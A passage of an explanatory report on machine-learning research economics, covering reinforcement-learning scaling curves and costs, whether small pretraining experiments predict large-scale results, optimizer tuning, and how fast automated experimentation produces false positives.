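Here R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. One method can beat another by having a higher ceiling or by approaching the same ceiling with less compute.

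The researchers fitted the curve for their largest run to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out the first 1,500 because early progress follows a different pattern. The run then continued to 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 steps, and the pass rate stayed close to the prediction. The method also worked on a larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama-4 Scout, where a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000.

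The main prediction was easier than a doubling of compute suggests, because the curve fitted for this setup put the model at 93% of its possible gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The choice of curve still mattered. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 100% from the same data, but the actual run levelled off at around 65%.

The fitted values also show why a short test can favour the wrong option:

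| Setup | Ceiling (A) | GPU-hours to half the gain (C_mid) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, batch size 768 | 61.0% | 2,542 |
| Batch size 2,048 | 64.5% | 10,909 |
| Up to 32,000 tokens per rollout | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| Llama-4 Scout, a larger model | 71.0% | 4,242 |

After 4,000 GPU-hours, the standard recipe has made about 70% of its possible gain and the larger batch only 15%, according to the fitted curves. A researcher who stopped there and compared pass rates would reject the larger batch, even though its fitted maximum is higher. Short tests can also miss instability. Khatri and colleagues' starting recipe broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and one modelled on DeepSeek's broke down after about 6,000.

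Several other choices changed the ceiling when the researchers tested them on the starting recipe. One was the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into parameter changes. Two newer loss functions, GSPO and CISPO, reached a clearly higher ceiling than the widely used DAPO. Another choice was numerical precision. The chips that generate rollouts and the chips that train on them run different code, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using higher precision in the model's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

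Khatri and colleagues list other choices as mainly affecting the speed of learning, such as how to average the loss over rollouts, how to scale the rewards, which problems to repeat, and whether to penalize long answers. But the choices that affect speed overlap with those that affect the ceiling. In an individual test, dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time also raised the ceiling. In the main text, they report that PipelineRL has a similar ceiling to the alternative, but in the appendix they count it among the few choices that shift the ceiling.

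The results changed again when they combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and then reversed one choice at a time. Every version ended up within about 2 percentage points of the same ceiling, no more than the variation between repeat runs. Even reversing the loss function or the precision fix made little difference to the ceiling, although the precision fix did help on the larger model. A change that looks important when added to a basic recipe may therefore help a good one much less.

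Khatri and colleagues tested their method mainly on mathematics, with some programming, and fitted their curves to results on problems similar to the training problems. They leave multi-turn agents to future research. The method may be less reliable for such agents because rollout lengths and tool response times vary more.

### Small tests and full runs

The cheapest reinforcement-learning tests cost very little. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) reports runs of 80 steps that trained small models to write summaries for a second, fixed model. Each run used 8 to 18 H100-hours. A full run on a small model can also be affordable. Training DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, took 3,800 GPU-hours on older A100 chips and cost about $4,500, according to its developers' figures in *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026).

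*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the best public record of reinforcement learning on a large model. Training started from DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, and used 512 H800 chips, a variant of the H100. R1-Zero, a version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, took about 198 hours to train. R1 itself took about 80 hours, and producing data for fine-tuning took another 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is about 147,000 GPU-hours, roughly 5% of what DeepSeek-V3's final training run took. The total excludes preliminary experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model and the work of human annotators.

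| Run | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.50 per GPU-hour | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 steps on a small model | 8–18 | $20–45 | 4–6 hours on 2–3 chips |
| Khatri and colleagues, first test of a design choice | 3,500–4,000 | $8,800–10,000 | About 2 days on 80 chips |
| Khatri and colleagues, longer test of a design choice | 16,000 | $40,000 | About 8 days on 80 chips |
| Khatri and colleagues, largest run | 100,000 | $250,000 | 52 days if on 80 chips |
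| DeepSeek-R1, including R1-Zero and data | 147,000 | $370,000 | About 12 days on 512 chips, excluding data |

The $2.50 figure is the H100 price from the pretraining price ladder. GB200 chips are newer and cost more to rent, so the cost estimates for Khatri and colleagues' runs are probably too low.

A comparable figure for an open model from 2026 is hard to find. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), on a Meituan model, describes an extended version of Hu and colleagues' asynchronous system running on mid-range chips. Hu and colleagues tested their system on 4,096 chips with an earlier LongCat model of about 500 billion parameters. One day on that many chips is about 98,000 chip-hours, nearly as many as the whole R1-Zero run used, although the chips differ.

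Slow scoring can affect which skills developers train. Guo and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning extensively for software engineering because slow evaluations held up the whole process. They report that R1 therefore improved little on DeepSeek-V3 in software engineering. Checking a mathematical answer takes almost no time by comparison, so a laboratory with a deadline has a reason to work on mathematics first, even if software skills would be worth more.

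### Whether post-training is still cheap

R1's 5% is larger than the shares below 1% that Davidson and colleagues reported for most techniques in 2023, but it still makes post-training look cheap. Like the 2023 figures, it excludes the cost of finding a recipe that works. Khatri and colleagues' whole study used about four times as many GPU-hours as their largest run. Testing one design choice at their smaller scale cost more than 40 times as much as the $210 pretraining experiment, and the longer test cost about 190 times as much.

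OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although each earlier generation of GPT had used far more than the last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new post-training methods. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New reasoning methods then let developers cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. For example, a model with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of conventional post-training would perform about as well as one with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of reasoning post-training.

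OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, or done far more post-training on a smaller model, but Epoch AI argues that OpenAI lacked the time and compute for the necessary experiments. Larger models take longer to produce rollouts, so each experiment on them is slower and more expensive. OpenAI would also have needed more high-quality training tasks, and it was under pressure from competitors to release something soon.

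OpenAI's projected R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5's final training run probably cost less than GPT-4.5's, but its development as a whole probably cost more. Epoch AI inferred most of this from outside the company and calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate. Still, the explanation fits the published experiments, where reliably comparing methods takes days and thousands of GPU-hours even on a model with 8 billion parameters.

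The compute used in final runs has also grown. OpenAI used more than ten times as much reinforcement-learning compute for its reasoning model o3 as for o1, and Khatri and colleagues cite a similar increase between xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4. Epoch AI mentions an estimate that this compute grows tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement-learning compute that started at 1% of pretraining compute would equal it after eight months. Epoch AI therefore expected in September 2025 that such growth could not last much more than a year.

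Longer tasks also raise the cost of each experiment. Khatri and colleagues' standard rollouts stop at about 14,000 tokens, while the production system that Hu and colleagues describe allows responses of up to 64,000. At the same speed per token, the longest rollout takes more than four times as long. Waiting for the slowest rollout is also a bigger problem with agents. *Heddle* (2026) measured the slowest agent rollout at over four times the median. Hu and colleagues' system sped up generation by up to 6.2 times on agent tasks, compared with 3.6 times on mathematics and reasoning with tools, because synchronous training had wasted more time on the agent tasks.

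## Experiments on whether small pretraining tests predict large-scale results

A pretraining experiment can cost $210 or $9 million, so researchers try most ideas on small models first. If an idea helps only small models, the laboratory finds out after paying for larger tests. It is harder for the laboratory to notice that it has wrongly dropped an idea that helps only large models, because it never runs the larger test that would have shown the benefit.

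### Shifts and slopes

Over a wide range, pretraining loss falls with training compute according to a power law:

loss = E + A × C^(−α)

C is the training compute in FLOP. E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. A sets the height of the curve, and α sets how quickly the loss falls. Plotting the loss minus E against C on logarithmic axes gives a straight line that slopes downwards, and α is its steepness.

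Some improvements shift the whole line to the left without changing its slope. If the improved model needs half the compute to reach one level of loss, it needs half the compute to reach any other. The compute-equivalent gain is then 2 at every scale, so a single small test is enough to measure it.

Other improvements change the slope. If the new line is steeper, the gain grows with compute. The new line may start above the old one and cross it later, so the new method is worse in small models and better in large ones. If the new line is flatter, an early advantage shrinks and can turn into a disadvantage. A test at one size gives only one point on each line, so it can't show whether the improvement shifted the line or changed its slope.

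### The transformer's growing lead

The clearest measured change of slope came with the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. It replaced the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* while trying to explain an earlier estimate that language-model training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023.

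They trained a modern transformer, an LSTM and a "retro" transformer with four components reverted to older versions. The transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the LSTMs had up to 20.5 million. For each design, they searched at a range of sizes for the best learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each training step. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, which are older Nvidia chips.

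The fitted value of α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The ratio of the LSTM's compute to the transformer's is then proportional to C^0.39, so it grows by a factor of about 2.4 with each tenfold increase in C.

Gundlach and colleagues have revised the paper, and the figures that Epoch AI and MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* give come from an earlier version:

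| | Earlier version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer's gain over the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Transformer's gain over the LSTM at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 26 | 29 |
| Extrapolated gain from all the improvements | Over 20,000 at 10²³ FLOP | 3,360 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| Share of the total from two scale-dependent improvements | 91% | 88% |

The revised paper reports its first two gains at fixed loss levels, and the transformer's compute at those levels, according to the fitted curve, is close to the amounts shown. The extrapolated totals differ partly because they are for different amounts of compute.

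In the revised total, switching from LSTMs to early transformers accounts for a factor of 352. The other scale-dependent improvement was a better rule for dividing compute between parameters and data. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* had recommended putting most additional compute into larger models. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* recommended increasing parameters and tokens equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to the newer rule brings a gain of about 1.2 times at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.7 times at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The older rule came from small experiments, and later researchers traced its error to the small size of the models, uncounted parameters, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training.

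Most other changes made little difference. A newer activation function (the simple non-linear operation inside each layer) raised efficiency by a factor of 1.17, rotary embeddings raised it by a factor of 1.44, and schedules for lowering the learning rate differed by less than 5%. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together predicted that the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but the measured figure was 1.33. Khatri and colleagues found a similar overlap in reinforcement learning, where choices that helped a basic recipe added little to a good one.

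The retro transformer's slope was 0.089, which Gundlach and colleagues treat as practically the same as the modern transformer's 0.093. Taken at face value, however, this difference would roughly double the modern design's advantage between 10²⁰ FLOP and the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of the largest known training run. A small error in the slope therefore matters a great deal when extrapolating over such a large range of compute.

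### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

Epoch AI's main objection is that no run used more than 10¹⁸ FLOP and the LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷. The estimate for 10²³ FLOP therefore extends the lines by at least five orders of magnitude, and slopes measured on tiny models may not hold that far.

Sensitivity tests by Gundlach and colleagues support this concern. When they made the difference between the two slopes 25% larger or smaller, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The LSTMs may also have been less well tuned, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and published very little on scaling LSTMs. Better settings could therefore narrow the gap.

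Some of the remaining ingredients come from other people's work. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, because these are difficult to test at small sizes. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two papers with higher estimates, one of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Both papers find that the gain grows with compute. If so, the share of progress that depends on scale could be higher than 88%.

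The direction of the transformer result seems fairly reliable, since the slopes differ clearly within the range of the experiments, but the exact gain at 10²³ FLOP is close to a guess.

The same data suggest that small tests would have revealed the transformer's promise. At 10¹⁵ FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of the $210 experiment, the transformer was nearly eight times as efficient as the LSTM. A researcher who ran one small test would have badly underestimated its advantage at larger scales but would not have rejected it. Tests at several sizes would also have shown the lead growing.

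Small experiments are most misleading when the lines for two methods cross. Suppose a new method and an old one had the slopes of the transformer and the LSTM, but their lines crossed exactly at the compute used in the $210 experiment. That experiment would show no difference between the methods. At a hundredth of that compute, the new method would need six times as much compute as the old one to reach the same loss, and most researchers would drop it. Yet at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, its compute gain would be about 370-fold. Few real cases are on record, perhaps because researchers abandoned the ideas involved.

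### The University of Chicago study

Josephson and four colleagues at the University of Chicago also found that the largest gains depend on scale, though their evidence is less direct. They added published improvements to a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters and estimated how much more compute the original would need to reach the same loss.

Three of the methods seemed useful at any scale: rotary embeddings; layer normalization, which keeps the values inside a model within a steady range; and FlashAttention, which moves less data in and out of a chip's memory. Together they had a gain of about 3.5. This isn't strictly comparable with the gains above, because FlashAttention saves time on the chip without reducing the number of operations. Multi-query attention, the memory-saving design whose value became clear only in larger models, had no measurable effect on training efficiency.

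Josephson contrasts this figure with gains of 10 to 50 or more from methods that need large amounts of compute, and suggests that such methods account for perhaps 99% of the historical total. The experiments can't establish that, because they used a single model size. The team classified the methods mainly by reviewing the literature. If a method appeared only in the largest published models, they took this as a sign that it depended on scale. But developers may leave a method out of small models for other reasons, such as the work needed to program it.

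The percentage also depends on how the total gain is divided into shares. Gundlach and colleagues use logarithms, which is reasonable when gains multiply. With this method, a 50-fold scale-dependent gain and a 3.5-fold scale-independent gain would make the scale-dependent share 76%. Nearly all the scale-dependent advances that Josephson's team found were the transformer and some of its derivatives, so the claim depends largely on one invention. Tom Davidson, co-author of the software-explosion analysis, disputes the claim's importance for future progress, arguing that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments.

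### Gains that shrink with fair tuning

Some results fail at larger scale because the original gain was never real. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and colleagues rebuilt many published changes to the transformer in one codebase and found that most did not meaningfully improve performance. A method can therefore fail to transfer to another laboratory's code even at the same model size.

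Research on optimizers has a similar problem. An optimizer is the rule that turns the error measured at each training step into changes to the parameters. The usual choice is AdamW, which adjusts each parameter separately. The newer optimizers Muon and Soap treat each layer's parameters as a table and adjust them together. Papers on new optimizers often claim to train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW.

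In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested ten alternatives to AdamW on models with 0.1 billion to 1.2 billion parameters. They first tuned each optimizer's hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training. They changed one setting at a time, kept any value that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until no change helped. They then compared how many tokens each optimizer needed to reach the same loss.

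Much of the new optimizers' advantage had come from comparing them with a poorly tuned AdamW. Many earlier papers took AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3. On a model with 100 million parameters, changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast, as large an improvement as those reported for many new optimizers. Using the same settings for every optimizer was also unfair, because an optimizer called Lion worked best with a weight decay (a slight shrinking of the parameters at each step) of about 0.6, while AdamW worked best with about 0.1.

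With careful tuning, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The best ones were 1.4 times as fast at 0.1 billion parameters but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At the larger size, their lower loss no longer brought better results on standard tests, where AdamW averaged 67.15% and Muon 66.98%. From curves fitted to 16 runs, Wen and colleagues predict that Muon will be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

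Stopping a test early made the comparison even less reliable. Developers normally lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and the loss curves of two optimizers can cross as it falls. The best optimizer also depended on the amount of data. Muon was best with about 20 to 80 tokens per parameter, but Soap and another optimizer, Kron, overtook it at 160. Developers often train models on far more data than that, so a researcher who used only short runs might choose the wrong optimizer even if the test model was full size.

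### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Even when a test on small models is fair, the best settings change with model size, and searching for new ones at full scale would cost too much. *Maximal update parameterization*, or μP, is a set of rules for adjusting them. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) credits Yang and colleagues with using it in 2021 to transfer settings between models of different widths (the number of values each layer passes to the next) without further tuning.

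The rule for AdamW follows from arithmetic. Each value a layer produces is a sum with one term for every value it receives, so a layer 16 times as wide has 16 times as many terms in each sum. In a training step, AdamW changes every parameter by roughly the learning rate, and the effects tend to add up rather than cancel out. With the same learning rate, the wider layer's output would therefore change about 16 times as much. Dividing the learning rate by 16 keeps the change the same size, so a rate of 0.008 in the small model becomes 0.0005 in the wide one.

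Other optimizers need different rules. Muon already controls the overall size of each layer's update, so its learning rate can stay the same when all layers widen together. In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that some large studies of Muon nevertheless used AdamW's rule. They suspect that such mistakes explain why researchers disagree about how well the newer optimizers scale.

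Muon, Soap and an older relative called Shampoo stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when Qiu and colleagues worked out separate rules for each optimizer and also reduced weight decay as the models widened. With the wrong rules, the advantage quickly disappeared. Even with μP, the best learning rate still drifted for some optimizers at realistic widths, and they had to add other corrections.

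Small errors in the settings can have such a large effect because loss falls slowly as compute increases. If α is 0.05, a 2% change in loss corresponds to a change of about 40% in the estimated compute. An optimizer that is 1.1 times as fast lowers the loss by only about 0.5%, which a slightly wrong learning rate can easily hide.

The disagreement between the two studies is unresolved. Wen and colleagues predicted the settings for their 1.2-billion-parameter models from smaller ones, then checked the prediction with a full search for AdamW. It was good for AdamW, but if it was less accurate for Muon, that could account for part of Muon's decline. Neither study tested models above 1.4 billion parameters, so the results don't show what happens at the frontier.

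Developers of much larger models have adopted Muon anyway, although the idea came from small experiments. The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a variant of it to train Kimi K2, and Qiu and colleagues cite Muon's success in training models with a trillion parameters. This makes it unlikely that Muon fails badly at scale, but measuring the size of the gain would require training the same model with AdamW as well.

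### How much tuning a small model needs

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) make a broader case for small tests. They argue that poor tuning is the main reason other researchers concluded that results from models below about 100 million parameters were unreliable, and that small models need more tuning than large ones.

Researchers fitted power laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, then checked the predictions on models with up to 268 million. With 4 or 16 randomly chosen combinations of settings at each size, no usable law appeared. With 64, a law was visible but predicted poorly, and it became accurate only with 256. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training also improved the predictions considerably, while different ways of counting parameters made little difference.

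Tuning became easier as the models grew. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random hyperparameter combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random attempts would therefore have a 28% chance of finding at least one such combination for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. This makes a small search particularly unreliable for the smallest models, which researchers use to save money.

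This extensive tuning is feasible because the models are so small. When data grows in proportion to parameters, training compute grows with the square of the parameter count. One run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million or 65,536 runs at 4 million. A 4-million-parameter model trains in less than an hour on one GPU.

Lourie and colleagues tried their method on whether transformers should apply normalization before each of their main operations (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm), a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. Most developers now use pre-norm. The test used 1,151 post-norm runs and 384 pre-norm runs at three sizes, which together took less compute than five runs at a billion parameters. At the price of the $210 experiment, the test would cost roughly $1,000, though very small models use chips less efficiently.

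The experiments favoured pre-norm, which was easier to tune and improved faster within the range tested. For much larger models, the fitted curves predicted that pre-norm would stay ahead if both designs were assumed to have the same irreducible loss, but implied that post-norm would eventually overtake it if each had its own. Small models are still far from their irreducible loss, so they give little information about it.

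Lourie and colleagues therefore advise researchers to look at how easy each design is to tune and how it compares with the others near the tested sizes, rather than choosing the design whose curve ends lowest. This advice seems sensible, but the evidence for it is limited to one case where the answer was already known. A test on ten unsettled questions, with predictions published before the large runs, would be much more convincing.

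### Why data is harder to test

The method also assumes that lower loss means a more capable model. Lourie and colleagues accept this only when the training data stays the same. A model trained on encyclopedias will predict encyclopedias better than forum posts, but that lower loss doesn't make it more useful. Researchers comparing datasets have to rely more on test questions, where small models often do little better than guessing. Lourie and colleagues therefore don't recommend their method for research on data.

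Small models can still help choose between datasets. *DataDecide* (2025), a project led by the Allen Institute for AI, trained models of many sizes on a range of datasets to test whether the small ones could identify the best data for larger ones. Comparing the datasets at one small size usually ranked them correctly, and fitting scaling laws to several sizes did not improve on this. However, the largest models in the project had about a billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have.

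The gap in scale between a small test and the full run may matter for data filtering. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought cites, finds that removing low-quality text helps when compute is scarce but helps less as compute grows, and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. One possible reason is that a strict filter leaves too little text for a large run, while a small run can take all its tokens from the best pages. A small test would be more realistic if it had the same ratio of unique text to total tokens as the planned large run, but it still might not reproduce how a larger model learns from low-quality text.

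### Which pretraining ideas small tests can screen

Screening changes to individual components, such as activation functions, positional encodings and the placement of normalization, takes little compute. In experiments so far, the gains have usually been modest and haven't varied much with scale. Researchers should test a promising change inside a complete modern recipe, since the gains from separate changes overlap. A change with a gain of only 1.1 may take several repeat runs to detect, because it lowers the loss so little.

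Optimizers and rules for choosing settings need to be tested at several model sizes, against a baseline tuned just as carefully. Much of the unreliability of small tests comes from skipping this work. Adding smaller sizes costs little. Training models with 250 million, 500 million and a billion parameters, each on 20 tokens per parameter, costs about $276 at the earlier prices, compared with $210 for the largest alone. Trying 64 combinations of settings at 125 million parameters would add $210.

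Researchers can also use small models to rule out clearly inferior datasets, provided the test questions are suitable. Small models are much less reliable for deciding how strictly to filter data for a very large run, or how to divide a large budget between parameters and tokens. For new architectures and mixture-of-experts designs, small tests can show a promising trend but not the eventual gain. A poor result at one small size is therefore weak evidence against a design, while a trend that improves across sizes is a good reason to run a larger test.

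How much larger the experiments need to be depends on the gap in compute between them and the final model. Lourie and colleagues successfully predicted results for 268 million parameters from models with 34 million, which is a gap of about 60 times in compute if data grows in proportion. The largest known training run used about 4 million times as much compute as the $210 experiment. A near-frontier experiment that uses 1% of the final run's compute has to predict across a gap of 100 times, which is much closer to the range where small tests have made successful predictions.

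## How fast feedback produces false positives

Fast tests let researchers try so many ideas that some useless ones are bound to score well. These false positives may come from luck, from a change that happens to suit one set of test questions, or from a flaw in the scoring program. Unlike the errors that come from using small models, they can occur in experiments of any size. An automated search that tries a thousand changes overnight is much more likely to produce one than a researcher who tries three a week.

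### Selection from noise

Suppose a researcher tries 100 changes to a training recipe, none of which has any effect, and measures each gain with a standard error of one point. About two thirds of the measured gains will fall between −1 and +1, but the largest will be about 2.5 points on average. The best of 10 useless changes would appear to gain about 1.5 points, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. These figures are proportional to the standard error, so if it were 4 points, the best of 100 useless changes would appear to gain about 10.

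In practice, some changes help a little and others do harm. If the true effects follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation s, and each measurement has standard error e, the average true gain behind a measured one is:

true gain = measured gain × s² ÷ (s² + e²)

With s = 0.5 and e = 1, the highest-scoring of 100 changes would appear to gain about 2.8 points, but its true gain would be under 0.6 on average, so the researcher would overestimate it fivefold. The search would still be useful, because a change picked at random would gain nothing on average.

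*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) gives an example from a search for extra reward signals in reinforcement learning. One method, CMA-ES, concentrated on variations of the best candidates so far, and another chose candidates at random. Both scored each candidate on three seeds per task (a seed is the number that fixes a program's random choices). The best CMA-ES candidate beat the best random candidate by 0.707 to 0.610. On ten fresh seeds, all three CMA-ES finalists scored lower, and the best random candidate finished ahead, by 0.632 to 0.596. Picking the highest of many noisy scores would explain those drops, but not why all three random-search finalists improved, so the new seeds may also have differed in difficulty. Research agents can also mistake noise for improvement, as they did in some tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

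### How many positive results are real

A test with a 5% false-positive rate passes 5% of useless ideas. Its power is the share of working ideas that it passes. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 ideas, of which 5% work, with a power of 80%:

| Ideas still passing | Working ideas (50 at the start) | Useless ideas (950 at the start) | Share of positive results that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one test | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |
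| After one independent repeat | 32 | 2.4 | 93% |
| After two independent repeats | 25.6 | 0.1 | Over 99% |

More than half of the first positive results are false, even though the test is reasonable. Repeating the test once removes nearly all of the false positives but also loses 8 of the 40 working ideas. The share of ideas that work may be closer to 1% in an automated search that makes changes almost at random. In that case, 14% of positive results are real after one test and 72% after a repeat.

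The repeat works this well only against false positives caused by chance. A change that suits the particular questions in a test set will suit them again on the next run, so the researcher needs new questions to detect the problem. New questions don't help if the change exploits a flaw in the scoring program, because the same program will score them. Suppose 1% of the useless ideas exploit such a flaw and pass every time. After one repeat, the share of passing ideas that are real improvements is then 73% instead of 93%, and further repeats don't raise it. A real gain can also fade with scale, as the advantage of new optimizers did in one of the pretraining studies, and a repeat at the same size won't reveal that.

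### Random rewards and weak baselines

In post-training, a gain can be large and easy to repeat and still have little to do with the method under test. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, for 300 steps of reinforcement learning. They kept the problems and settings the same but replaced the usual reward for correct answers with worse and worse substitutes. These were the model's gains on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

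| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The answer the model gave most often before training | 27.1 |
| Selected wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Half of all rollouts, at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

The random reward contained no information about mathematics, yet it produced nearly three quarters of the full gain. The wrong and random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. Two published training methods, TTRL and One-Shot RL, also consistently improved Qwen models but often did nothing for the others. A researcher who tested a new reward only on Qwen could therefore see a gain of 20 points and attribute it to the wrong cause.

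Shao and colleagues suggest that training strengthened a habit the model already had. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. This rose to over 90% even with useless rewards. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. In a later version of the paper, they attribute the increase to clipping, a limit on how far each update can change the model, which tends to strengthen whatever the model already does often.

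More code can't explain the whole gain. If both kinds of answer had stayed as accurate as before, going from 65% to 90% code would have added about 8 points, and going to 100% would have added less than 12. Leaked test questions may account for some of the rest. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that the Qwen model, given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, completed the text exactly for 54.6% of problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. It leaves the question open, partly because other researchers have since reported gains from random rewards on models outside the Qwen family.

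The starting score was also low. Shao and colleagues measured 49.4% for the untrained model, while *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured 64.3% for the same model on the same problems after tuning the evaluation settings. Random rewards raised the score to about 71%, a gain of 21 points over the lower baseline but only 6 or 7 over the higher one. The comparison is rough because the two setups differ, but it suggests that better settings could have produced much of the gain without any training. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) also concludes that the usual starting score is probably too low.

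### Seeds and small mathematics tests

Hochlehnert and colleagues mainly studied luck in the evaluation itself. They ran nine reasoning models 20 times each on standard mathematics tests, changing only the random seed, and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. Scores varied most on small tests. AIME 2024, a popular choice, has only 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Running the same model on different computer clusters changed its score by up to 8 points.

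They then re-tested published models under the same conditions, with ten seeds for each AIME test. The gains below are relative to each method's starting model. R1-Distill-1.5B is a small model that was trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked answers.

| Method | Starting model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | R1-Distill-1.5B | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| FastCuRL | R1-Distill-1.5B | +7.6 | +4.7 |
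| DeepScaleR | R1-Distill-1.5B | +8.3 | +8.0 |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +7.3 | +0.1 |
| LIMR | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | +10.0 | −0.9 |

The Open-RS developers reported gains of 10–15% on several tests, but chance could produce a gain of that size. R1-Distill-1.5B's score on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 4.8 points between seeds, so the best of ten variants with no real improvement, each run once, would beat the model's average by about 7 points. Averaging ten seeds per variant would reduce that margin to about 2 points.

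The Oat-Zero and LIMR results are harder to attribute to chance, because their gains on the 2024 questions were several times the standard error and disappeared on the 2025 questions. Either the methods or the underlying model had probably overfit to older problems. FastCuRL's drop from 7.6 to 4.7 is only about one standard error, so it is weak evidence of overfitting. DeepScaleR kept almost all of its gain.

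These results don't show that reinforcement learning fails in general. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and several methods clearly improved Qwen's base models, although usually by less than Qwen's own instruction tuning did. The ten-seed check averages out luck in generating answers, but it uses the same 30 questions and the same trained model each time, and a second training run could turn out differently.

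### Validation scores in agent search

Automated research agents usually improve a program by trying many versions and keeping those that score best on validation data, which is reserved for comparing versions. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) studied this on MLE-bench Lite, a set of 22 tasks from the data-science competition site Kaggle. Each agent had 24 hours and one GPU to write and train models. The final score came from separate test data, and an agent earned a medal if that score ranked high enough among those of the human competitors.

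For one agent, AIDE, the medal rate implied by its validation scores kept rising over the 24 hours, while its actual medal rate levelled off and fell slightly. Toledo and colleagues picked the version with the best test score from each agent's finished search, instead of the one with the best validation score. This raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, depending on the search method. For the two more exploratory methods, this selection worked as well as using test scores throughout the search, so the agents had already found good solutions but failed to choose them. Letting an agent submit its three best versions added about 10 percentage points.

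A better selection method probably couldn't gain the full 9 to 13 points, because test scores also contain luck and picking the highest one favors lucky results.

Toledo and colleagues described the gap as overfitting, but a follow-up, *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), attributes it mostly to noise. Earlier agents reported their own scores, divided the data differently from one attempt to the next, and sometimes had bugs that inflated the result. In the new system, agents trained on 80% of the labelled data, a separate program scored each version on another 10%, and the last 10% was used only to choose the final version. On 30 Kaggle tasks, the agents beat an average of 81.5% of competitors after 24 hours and 83.1% after 72, so longer searches no longer made results worse.

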